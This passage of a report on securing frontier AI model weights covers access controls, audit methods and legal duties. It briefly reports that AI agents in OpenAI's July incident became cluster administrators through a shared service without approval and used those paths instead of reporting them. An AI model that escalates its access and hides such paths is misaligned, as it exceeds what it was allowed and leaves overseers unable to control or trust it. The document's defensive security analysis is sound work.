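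An emergency procedure lets the engineer open the files without a second person's approval. The system alerts the security team immediately, ends the access after about an hour, and records every action. The next day, someone outside the engineer's team checks that the emergency was real and that the engineer did only what it required.

A review the next day is too late to prevent a theft, so the egress limit should stay in force throughout. The procedure should also restore access to only one checkpoint.

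Employees will use the emergency procedure for ordinary work if the normal one is too slow. A developer can track how often they use it and why. A rise from two uses a month to thirty probably means that the normal approvers are unavailable or overloaded, and the developer should fix that before employees get used to bypassing them.

### Who can change the code, the safeguards and the rules

Someone who can change a training program may be able to copy the weights without having permission to read them. A few extra lines could make the program save a second copy elsewhere or train the model to behave harmfully. Anthropic said in a 2025 report that it requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code. A named team owns the critical parts, and each change carries a digital signature that identifies its author. The company also checks signatures when it builds software,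 which makes it harder to get one version approved and run another.

Too much code can overwhelm reviewers as easily as too many permissions. Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which leaves people more time for the important changes. But if one Claude agent writes a change and another reviews it, they may share blind spots, so a flaw or hidden instruction that gets past one may get past both. A person should still have to approve any change to the program that loads or saves weights.

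Safeguard settings can matter as much as the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, says that the public model Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5's filters block more requests. An employee who can switch off those filters can therefore give outsiders much of what Anthropic withholds without copying or changing the weights.

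A wrong setting can have the same effect by accident, as when Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without their biological filters for almost a year. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It would be sensible to keep the filters on by default, require a second person to approve any exemption, and end the exemption when the test is over.

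The access rules need the most protection, because someone who can edit the list of approvers can approve anything. In 2024, Anthropic planned to define new infrastructure in files and have its security team review the changes, which leaves a record of who changed which rule. The Frontier Model Forum recommends dividing duties so that no single person or team can make changes with a broad effect, and requiring two or more administrators for security-critical tasks.

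For the eight storage administrators in the earlier example, this could mean that changing permissions requires any two of them to act together. A different team should control the logs and the egress limit. Otherwise two dishonest administrators could give themselves access, raise the limit and delete the evidence.

### What developers say they do

The three developers' documents describe some of the same controls in different amounts of detail.

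| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval for access to weights | Yes | Yes | Possible at its security level 3 |
| Limits on outgoing data | Preliminary in May 2025 | Restricted by default where models run | Measures against theft possible at level 3 |
| Isolation of weights | A possible later step | Models run in isolated environments | Possible at level 4 |
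| Number of people with access | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets security goals for models with particular abilities but does not specify the exact measures. For a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 for one that can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities.

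Google DeepMind's security levels follow RAND's general goals but not its detailed list of measures, which contains RAND's caps on access. RAND says the list is not a compliance standard. Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security than it recommends if, for example, other developers protect similar models no better. If every developer used that test, none would have to improve. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new level but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement.

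In 2024, RAND listed reducing the number of authorised people as an urgent priority and thought that most of its urgent measures were feasible within about a year. More than two years later, outsiders still can't tell from these documents whether any of the three companies is down to the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted. A company could use two-party authorization and expiring access with 15 authorised people or with 500. It could publish the number without telling an attacker much, ideally along with how many people have a path to the weights.

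Outside auditors have checked some of the companies' claims. Anthropic reports that auditors examined the early design of its 2025 controls and suggested important improvements. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also been audited under general security standards such as SOC 2. These audits are better evidence than a company's word, but the public certificates don't show how many exceptions a control has or how many service accounts can bypass it.

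Before its July incident, OpenAI had said, accurately, that people need approval from several others to get into storage that holds weights. That statement did not cover the package service through which agents became administrators of a cluster without asking for approval. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the incident, says that the company has removed vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent privileges. It also designed its new network controls so that breaking into one service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. At that point, however, the company had only started to put the stronger requirements into effect.

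Anthropic's roadmap includes a list of mostly secret improvements to its 2025 protections and a target of completing "a strong majority" of them by July 2027. In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams by early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the broadest security goal is several months later.

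### Does tight access slow research?

OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay very substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

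Neither company says how much of the delay came from restricting access. Much of OpenAI's work went into isolating and monitoring agents, and Anthropic was also working on the model's behaviour. Companies that put off security for years may also have to do a lot of work at once that they could have done gradually.

The time routinely lost to approvals depends mainly on how many people need them. If 2,000 researchers each request the weight files twice a month and wait ten minutes each time, they lose 8,000 hours a year, about four people's full-time work. If 15 people request the files and everyone else uses a tool that runs the model, the loss is 60 hours a year. Building a tool good enough that researchers don't miss the files takes more work than the approvals do.

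If the tool is bad, people will work around it, and a private copy of a checkpoint would defeat most of the controls described here. A developer should treat frequent workarounds as a fault in the tool and fix it, while making private copies technically difficult. Punishing people who admit to a workaround would mostly lead others to hide theirs.

Tight access might also reduce scrutiny inside the company, though this is a weak objection to restricting the weight files themselves. Researchers who look for deception or dangerous abilities may need a model's internals, but they can study them through a controlled tool. Employees can't warn about a problem they aren't allowed to see, but reading the raw weights wouldn't show them whether the company is behaving responsibly. After its July incident, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, so that it would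 not have to wait behind other work.

The objection is much stronger when a company restricts code, test results and internal discussions. Anthropic's 2024 plans included dividing up access to training techniques, which would make theft harder but also leave fewer employees able to notice a dangerous shortcut. A company can restrict the details of a technique while keeping its safety results and plans open to staff. Similarly, Anthropic shares its full roadmap with all full-time employees and publishes a redacted version.

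### Would a state get in anyway?

Critics of expensive security can point out that the most capable states may succeed whatever a developer does. In 2024, RAND agreed that this was true for models connected to the internet, and thought the measures needed to stop such states might take about five years to develop. Anthropic's 2025 standard did not require protection against states that specifically targeted the company.

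Most potential thieves are less capable than top intelligence agencies. LLaMA and Miqu leaked through people with approved copies, and an amateur can use an exposed credential. Even if one state is certain to steal a model, tight access controls can still keep it from criminals and other states. That state would probably keep its copy secret, whereas a public leak makes the model available to everyone.

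The controls also make it harder for a state to steal weights. An intelligence service that can bribe any one of 283 people has many chances to find someone in debt or angry with the company. If it must recruit two of 15, or break into a chip as well as an account, the operation will take longer and somebody is more likely to notice. Even the best-resourced service can run only a limited number of such operations at once.

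Delaying a thief is more useful for weights than for most secrets because models become outdated quickly. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Under a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, a compressed copy of the weights takes 9.5 months to leave the network. By the time a Chinese thief had all of it, Chinese developers might have a model almost as good. Exceptions to the limit matter so much because they could give the thief a faster route.

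The objection is stronger against measures needed only to stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind argues that although states may want models that help with cyberattacks, automated defences could limit the damage from a theft, so the benefit of security above level 2+ probably does not justify the harm to innovation. It also expects its recommended levels to help little unless the whole field adopts them, because a state can steal a similar model from the least careful developer.

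Removing a forgotten group of 60 people from the access list takes almost no money or effort and helps against every kind of attacker, including a state. A developer that expects a state to get in through a supplier anyway may reasonably hesitate to move all its research onto an isolated network, but that expectation doesn't justify leaving the group on the list.

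## How automated audits can detect drift

Removing a forgotten group takes minutes once somebody notices it, but managers who review permissions every few months often miss it. A program can check for such groups every day, or every time a setting changes.

### Approved, effective and used access

Drift detection compares three lists. Approved access is what an authorized person has agreed to. Effective access is what an identity can reach, according to the access graph. Used access is what identities have done over some period, according to the logs.

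In the earlier checkpoint folder example, the developer had approved eight identities, but 308 could read the files. Suppose the logs show that only five of the 308 opened the folder in the past 90 days. Comparing effective access with approved access reveals the 300 people let in by mistake, while comparing it with used access also reveals the three researchers who had moved to other teams.

| Mismatch | Usual meaning | Data needed |
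|---|---|---|
| Effective but not approved | A wrong setting, an inherited permission or an indirect path | The approved list; settings from every system on the path |
| Effective but not used | A permission that somebody probably no longer needs | Settings; logs that go back far enough to include rare tasks |
| Used but not approved | Somebody is already using access that nobody agreed to | The approved list; logs |
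| Approved but not effective | Somebody can't do their work, or the approval is out of date | The approved list; settings |
| Used but apparently not effective | The access graph lacks an edge, or a session has outlasted its permission | Settings; logs with exact times |

An audit would have flagged Joshua Schulte's open administrator session at the CIA as use without effective access, if he had not been able to delete the logs. But an employee who uses approved access to steal files produces no mismatch. Drift detection would therefore have missed Linwei Ding, so a developer still needs the monitoring described earlier.

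### Comparing live settings with a written record

Many companies describe their cloud systems in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. A program, most often one called Terraform, reads the files and changes the systems to match. Since the company keeps every version of the files, it has a record of who approved each setting. An audit can use this record in four steps:

1. A second person approves each change to the files before Terraform applies it.
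2. Every hour, the audit program reads the live settings from the cloud.
3. It lists every difference from the latest approved version.
4. For each difference, somebody either reverses the change or gets it approved and adds it to the files.

Differences arise because engineers also change live settings directly. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews at a major cloud provider, reports that engineers do this to make urgent repairs, try out different settings or find faults, and then forget to update the files.

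Terraform can detect changes only to resources it already manages. If an engineer creates a new storage area by hand and copies a checkpoint into it, the comparison shows no difference. But every tool that changes a cloud system sends requests to the provider's API, and the provider can log those requests. Yang and colleagues built a program, NSync, that finds changes made outside Terraform in these logs and uses a language model to update the Terraform files to match. In 372 test cases, it produced a correct update on the first attempt 80 percent of the time and within three attempts 97 percent.

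Those percentages measure how well NSync corrected the record, not how many changes it detected. NSync assumes the changes were legitimate. A developer should not let such a program update the record of who can read its weights, because the program could mark a wrong setting as approved.

### Queries that should return nothing

An audit can also list every identity with a path to the weights, remove the approved ones from the list, and raise an alert if any are left. For the developer with 15 approved readers and 283 actual ones, it would return 268 identities.

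Such a query needs no judgement about what counts as unusual, because a single name in its results is enough to act on. A developer can write similar queries for links that open the storage without an account, or for service accounts with no human owner. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the software company Stedi's system for proving that its own staff and accounts can never reach customers' data.

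Proof is useful here because access rules can depend on the user, the file, the action, the network address and other conditions, and nobody can try every combination. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) program that turns rules into logical formulas and reasons about all possible requests at once.

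Their example is a university folder. Policy *X* lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy *Y* lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. To find out whether *Y* allows everything that *X* allows, Zelkova checks whether this formula is true for every request:

(*X*₀ or *X*₁) implies (*Y*₀ and not *Y*₁).

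Here *X*₀ and *X*₁ stand for the permissions of the students and the assistants, *Y*₀ for everybody's permission, and *Y*₁ for the exception. The formula is always true, but its reverse is not, because *Y* also lets strangers read the answers. Someone who wrote *Y* while thinking only about students could easily overlook this.

For model weights, the developer would write a boundary policy that allows only approved identities to read the storage. Zelkova would then search for a request that the live policy allows and the boundary forbids. If it proves there is none, the live policy, as written, gives no other identity read access. Such a proof is possible despite Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's impossibility result because Zelkova examines the current rules, not every way they might change.

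In a test on a million randomly chosen questions, Zelkova answered 99 percent within 160 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every change. AWS's security team runs it on the company's own accounts. When a check fails, the system sends a ticket to the owner and closes it once the owner has fixed the policy. Zelkova returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or can't process a rule. If the policy controls access to model weights, the developer should treat "unknown" as a failed check until somebody has looked at it.

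Few companies have staff who can write formal rules. According to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, AWS's Access Analyzer therefore finds the access that exists and has the customer identify which of it is intended. In June 2025, AWS added a daily list of every user and role inside a company that can reach a chosen store, taking several layers of policy into account (AWS, 2025). The tool also reports unused roles, keys and passwords, so it covers both effective and used access.

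The customer still has to work out which people can act as each role on the list. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says that the tool doesn't report access by AWS's own services or internal service accounts, so its findings can't resolve the dispute over which cloud staff could reach Anthropic's weights.

### Comparing people with their colleagues

When a company has no list of approved access, a program can look for people whose permissions differ from those of similar colleagues. Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg (2010) tested one such program, *Baaz*, on a file server at their own organisation. Baaz first groups together folders that exactly the same people can open. It then compares those people with a known group, such as an email list, and flags small differences. If everyone in human resources can open a folder and so can one person from facilities, that person may have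 access by mistake. Baaz also compares similar sets of folders with each other.

The server had 105,682 folders, and Baaz made 39 suggestions. After repeats were removed, the administrator and the folders' owners confirmed ten cases of excess access and eight of missing access. The excess cases had given seven people access to 1,639 folders. In one case, an owner had misspelt a name and given access to an unrelated employee. Thirteen suggestions were wrong, but nine of those concerned missing access.

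The researchers then spent two days asking owners about 276 folders and found four cases of excess access that Baaz had missed. Baaz had therefore found ten of the 14 cases, or 71 percent. It missed two of the four because it couldn't read a private email list. False alarms were more common when Baaz compared email lists with the organisation chart. Only six of its 18 suggestions about excess access were right, and five more were legitimate exceptions.

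Baaz has a serious weakness as a tool for protecting weights, because it treats large differences in access as intentional. If somebody opens a folder to 200 engineers at once, no single engineer looks out of place. Peer comparison is better at finding one person who kept an old permission than at finding a mistake like the one that opened Homeland Security's intelligence library to everyone.

*Lost in Permissions* (2026) applies a similar idea to apps that connect to Microsoft 365, comparing each app's permissions with those of apps that do similar work. Nobody had a list of which apps had suspicious permissions, so the researchers tuned their detectors on artificial cases, which they made by changing one to four common permissions, and as many rare ones, in a fifth of the apps. A detector that finds these changes may still miss a dangerous permission that many apps share.

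*Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2011) describes a program that uses past behaviour to find missing permissions. It used records of 10,911 attempts by 29 people to open 25 doors. The program learned, for example, that people who use a certain office usually also use the nearby lab, and predicted who would soon need access. It identified 58 percent of the access that owners were willing to give but had not yet set up.

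The program could prevent some excess access, although it can't find it. People in the study needed a permission corrected on the spot 212 times, and 21 of those corrections took more than an hour. Such delays can lead to the over-broad fixes described earlier. With the program's predictions, owners could have set up access in advance and prevented 43 percent of the delays.

### Learning the rules from access logs

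*Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes another program, P-DIFF, which works from logs of who requested what and whether the system allowed it, so it doesn't need to read the settings. From these logs, it learns if-then rules and when each one changed. If the system has always refused outsiders a certain file and then allows one to access it, P-DIFF prompts an administrator to check whether the change was intended.

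Researchers tested P-DIFF on logs from five systems, where it found 93 of 99 rule changes and raised 12 false alarms. They had no record of real changes for four of the systems, so they invented some and calculated what the logs would have shown. The fifth system, Wikipedia, had 25 real changes, and P-DIFF found them all with no false alarms. Most of the six changes it missed involved resources that people rarely opened.

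Weight files may go weeks without being opened by anyone but the usual service accounts. P-DIFF can't detect that a folder is open to the wrong people until one of them uses it, and by then that person may have a copy. It would still be useful after an incident. Given a suspicious access, P-DIFF found the rule change that had allowed the access in 283 of 303 cases, which investigators could use to work out how long the files had been exposed.

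### Decoys and attempts at forbidden access

A decoy is a file that looks valuable but nobody has a reason to open. A developer can put a fake checkpoint beside the real ones and raise an alert whenever somebody reads it. If two of 20 checkpoint folders are decoys and an intruder opens five at random, the chance of an alert is about 45 percent. An insider who knows which checkpoint to take will avoid the decoys. Backup programs and AI agents exploring the file system will also set off alerts. The developer can exclude the backup programs and tell the agents' users what happened.

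*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests changes to access rules before they take effect. The system runs a copy of the application with read-only access to the real data, sends it the same requests under the old and new settings, and reports any requests that get a different response.

When the system generated every combination of user, file and action, it found all the changes that the researchers had planted in five real systems. When it only repeated requests from old logs, it found 0 to 80 percent of them. One company's logs covered 1.4 days, and none of the changes affected any request in them.

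The researchers also tested 193 publicly available configurations of popular web applications and reported 168 vulnerabilities in 72 of them. Maintainers have confirmed 54 and rejected eight as false alarms. In one case, an administrator had blocked public access to database files ending in ".sql" but not to compressed ones ending in ".sql.gz". A rule that protects checkpoints by file name could miss compressed copies in the same way.

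For a weight store, a developer can run a simpler test:

1. The security team puts a harmless file in the store with the same permissions as the weights.
2. It creates test accounts for an ordinary employee, a contractor and an evaluation job.
3. Every hour, each account tries to read the file, and so does a program with no account. All four attempts should fail.
4. An approved account then tries, and should succeed. Without this step, a broken network would look like perfect security.

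### How long a fault lasts

Suppose an audit runs every *T* days and has a probability *p* of catching a particular fault each time. A fault that begins at a random moment waits *T*/2 days on average for the next check. Catching it takes 1/*p* checks on average, so it also lasts through 1/*p* − 1 further gaps of *T* days. The mean delay is therefore

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

| Time between checks | Mean delay if each check catches 50 percent | Mean delay if each check catches 95 percent |
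|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 135 days | 50 days |
| 7 days | 10.5 days | 3.9 days |
| 1 day | 1.5 days | 13 hours |
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 33 minutes |

The Department of Homeland Security took 55 days to discover that its intelligence library was open. Quarterly checks that catch half of all faults would take more than twice as long, on average, to find such a fault, while good daily checks would find it in about half a day. Running a mediocre check more often usually shortens this delay more than improving an infrequent check does.

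Manual reviews may do far worse. The access review figures given earlier, 228 excessive permissions and 12 removed, would put *p* at about 5 percent. With quarterly reviews, the mean delay would then be about four and a half years.

The formula assumes that each check is a fresh chance to find the fault. That is reasonable for a manager who missed a fault because they were tired and might find it next time, but a program that can't detect a fault today won't detect it tomorrow either. If a daily program covers 95 percent of possible faults, it finds those within a day. Running it every hour wouldn't find the rest, so a developer needs at least one other method that can detect faults the program misses.

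Some checks need a person, for example to decide whether the reason on an access request was genuine. If there are too many requests, an auditor can check a sample. Suppose *K* of *N* grants are bad and the auditor checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one bad grant is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 1,000 grants, ten of them bad, an auditor who checks 100 has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. Raising that to 95 percent means checking about 260.

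Sampling can show whether a process works, but it is not a reliable way to find every fault. If ten of 1,000 grants are bad, an auditor who checks a random 100 will find one of them on average. If only one is bad, the chance of finding it is 10 percent, and one bad grant may be enough to expose model weights. Developers should therefore use software to check every permission on the weights and keep sampling for questions that need judgement.

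### OpenAI's plan to test its own rules

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI said it was developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research systems. The tools are meant to check more often that "critical security invariants" (rules that must always hold) are being met. OpenAI is also adding tripwires and automated tests of whether controls still work. It plans to give all its research environments the same basic monitoring, which will cover changes to identities and permissions.

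Models may find paths that no query covers, as the July agents did. But those agents also ran on OpenAI's own models, and they used the paths instead of reporting them. Tests like these should aim at decoys, and a separate system should record every attempt so the company doesn't depend on the model's own report. As of August, OpenAI's existing security teams were still doing the first assessments, and the company was working towards continuous testing by agents.

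### Where audits go wrong

An audit that compares actual access with an approved list can't detect excess access that is already on the list. Excess access can get onto the list when a tool prompts owners to confirm which existing access is intended, because approving all of it is quickest. The list should start empty, and each entry should have a reason and an end date.

A carefully written access policy can become too broad even if nobody changes it. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of cloud applications, points out that providers keep splitting broad permissions into narrower ones. A policy that was as tight as possible when written may now allow more than it needs to, even though the live settings still match the record exactly.

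Audits miss access that leaves no record, such as the link that exposed Microsoft's storage account. A failed scan can also look like a clean one. In *Demo*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) tested a drift detector called tfdrift on more than 150 groups of cloud settings. At first, 80 percent of the scans failed because of missing files. After a fix, 85 percent of the scans worked. An audit program should report what it could not check as prominently as what it found.

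AI agents can have the same trouble. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for faults in cloud systems while one of its monitoring tools returned nothing, without an error message. Its success rate at detecting faults fell from 50 to 40 percent. The researchers' own system checks each point with two different tools before concluding anything. Across all tasks with a broken tool, it succeeded 50 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the ordinary agent. Both used a fairly weak open-weight model, so current agents would probably do better, but checking with a second tool is sensible for any of them.

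Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes to a test system, eight of which affected security. Showing only the more serious kinds of change cut the alerts to 17 but missed one of the eight. The paper reports that this kept 94 percent of the security changes, but seven of eight is 87.5 percent. Context can help rank alerts. In *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026), adding information about surrounding systems and recent activity cut the error in risk scores by 74 percent on 534 observations from AWS.

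A developer can avoid such a trade-off for its weights, because a single store should have few enough permission changes for somebody to review them all. Only changes elsewhere in the company would need filtering. Staff also need to know in advance how to respond to an alert, so that they don't let the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026.

Finally, an attacker can use the audit program itself to gain access. To work out effective access, the program has to read settings and logs from many systems, which would show an intruder every path to the weights. It doesn't need permission to read the weights themselves. If it can also reverse changes, it is in effect an administrator and should appear as one in the access graph. It is safer to limit the program to reporting and a few narrow actions, such as removing a newly added group.

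### An audit plan for one weight store

Suppose the developer with 283 people on a path to its weights has made the cuts described earlier. The 33 people who remain are 15 researchers, eight storage administrators and ten engineers. Three service accounts load and save the files. The developer could audit the store as follows.

| Measure | How often | What triggers action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
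| Identities with a path to the weights, other than the approved 36 | At every change, and daily | One name | Security engineer on call |
| Differences between live settings and the approved record | Hourly | Any change to permissions, encryption keys, logs or the egress limit | Security engineer on call |
| Forbidden reads by the test accounts | Hourly | One success, or one missing result | Testing team |
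| People who open weight files without a matching approved request | Continuously | One case | Investigations team |
| Reads of the decoy checkpoint | Continuously | One read | Investigations team |
| Weight files outside the store | Daily | One copy without an owner and a deletion date | Head of storage |
| Permissions that nobody has used for 30 days | Weekly | Removal, unless the lead renews it with a reason | Research lead |
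| Reasons given on access requests, in a random sample of ten | Monthly | One false or empty reason, after which the auditor reads them all | Auditor outside the research teams |

Each owner is a named person with a deputy, because an alert sent to a whole team may go unanswered. The eight storage administrators don't own any of the checks on their access, and they can't change the audit program or its logs. The research lead should renew the administrators' emergency permission to repair the store even if nobody has used it.

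The developer also has to test the audit. Once a week, the testing team plants a harmless fault, such as letting a test account read the decoy, without telling the people who respond to alerts. The share of these faults that the audit finds is an estimate of *p*. The estimate takes a while to become reliable, because an audit that finds all of the first 20 faults could still have a true rate as low as 86 percent. The team should vary the faults, because repeating one only tests whether the audit can find that fault.

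The developer still needs the egress limit because even good hourly checks take 33 minutes on average to detect drift, which is long enough to copy a 250-gigabyte model at one gigabit per second.

Suppose a training run stops at 2 a.m., and an engineer restarts it by giving the whole engineering group read access to the store. The change triggers the first query in the table, which returns the names of the 190 engineers, out of 200, who lack approval. The security engineer on call removes the group's access and uses the emergency procedure to give the run access to the one checkpoint it needs. The investigations team checks the logs to see whether any of the 190 opened a file in the meantime. The next day, someone asks the engineer why the emergency procedure wasn't the obvious choice.

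## Outside audits, company commitments and legal duties

A company's internal access auditors usually answer to the same executives as the people they check. Two OpenAI employees said executives there put the testing schedule ahead of their warnings about monitoring. An outside auditor doesn't risk losing a job at the company and can report to customers, regulators or the public. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see.

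### What each kind of audit tests

Many software companies buy a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines security controls that the company itself has described. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

Suppose the developer with 15 approved readers and 283 actual readers lists a quarterly review of the researchers' group as one of its controls. The auditor sees that a manager signed off on every review and passes the control, even though the review misses the engineers who get in through a service account.

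The auditor may also check 25 of the year's 1,000 access requests. If ten of the 1,000 lacked proper approval, the chance of finding at least one is about 22 percent. The sample can't include access that nobody requested, so it would have missed the setting that opened Homeland Security's intelligence library.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security risks. To get a certificate, the company has to show an outside certifier that it assesses its risks, chooses controls and corrects failures. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it could include the service that customers use and leave out the research clusters that store checkpoints.

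In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company does what it committed to in its policy. If the policy requires a second person's approval each time someone opens the weight files, the reviewer can check that every read in the logs has a matching approval. If the policy only limits access to people who need it, the developer could argue that all 283 people with access need it. A reviewer of Anthropic's 2025 security standard would first have had to decide whether cloud providers' staff counted as insiders.

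In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in. Suppose they start with the logins of five employees chosen at random from 2,000, and always find a path from those logins to the weights if one exists. They would succeed about 53 percent of the time if 283 employees had a path, and 8 percent of the time if 33 did. Success proves that a path exists, but the testers may stop there without learning how many other employees have one. The developer can also put systems off limits, as OpenAI did with the forum from which Hacktron's researchers reached its code.

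An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can talk to staff and read internal documents. This is the best way to learn about access that everyone there takes for granted, provided the assignment covers access.

| Type of audit | Excess access it could find | Excess access it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Leavers' accounts and unapproved requests, if they are in the sample | Inherited permissions and paths through service accounts |
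| ISO 27001 | A missing process for removing access | Most individual permissions; systems outside the certificate |
| Review against the company's policy | Access that breaks a specific promise | Access that the policy doesn't mention |
| Penetration test | Wrong settings and unintended paths | Other paths to the same files; systems that are off limits |
| Embedded evaluator | Wide access that staff consider normal | Anything outside the agreed topic |

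None of these audits normally includes a count of everyone with a path to the weights, but a developer could commission one. Accountants already offer a service called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out exact steps that the client has approved and report the results without giving an overall opinion. For weights, the steps could be to read the live settings and run the previous section's query for unapproved identities. The auditor should take the settings directly from the systems, because a spreadsheet from the developer's staff could be as unreliable as the one the NSA used to track its privileged users.

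### Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers cloud technicians whether they count as internal or external, so the dispute over Anthropic's policy does not arise here.

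However, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets no minimum level of security. Its stated aim is "more transparency", and a developer that lets 500 people read the weights can comply by describing its practices accurately and following them. A developer's framework must also cover how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), but the law does not require an audit of access.

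The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with the $78 million in computing it cost to train GPT-4. Employees who report violations get extra protection, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to weights, or even their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that merely finds 268 unapproved people with a path to its weights does not have to report it.

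The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this reliance on companies' own rules. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it argues that agencies should be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act, which then required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

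New York has since rewritten the act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it closely follows the Californian law, with a few important differences. The law firm Davis Polk writes that large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

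A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules as well as enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to limit privileged accounts and review everyone's access at least once a year. It might try to write similar rules for AI developers, which could affect access to weights, though nobody has yet tested how far its new powers go.

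Both state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.

The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 explains what this means, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

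Under the code's security measures, a developer keeps a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights. It explicitly authorises the people and programs that need access, and audits this access at least every six months. It also limits how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted tool, and guards against insider threats. These measures come closer than either state law to requiring a count, although the code sets no maximum number of people. Six months is also a long gap, because a twice-yearly check that catches 95 percent of faults takes about 100 days on average to find one, by the formula in the previous section.

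| Law | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | The framework and a report on each new model, both with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The published framework |
| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risks |

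The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Almost any detail about access to weights could fall under cybersecurity. Developers must keep the redacted passages for five years, so the attorney general could check them later, but public readers can't tell whether a redacted number is 15 or 500. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must also disclose whether third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, though that would not reveal whether the evaluators looked at permissions.

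### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

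Each company promised to set up controls that monitor its models and an internal team to make sure the controls work. It also promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this work. The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

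- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review its compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

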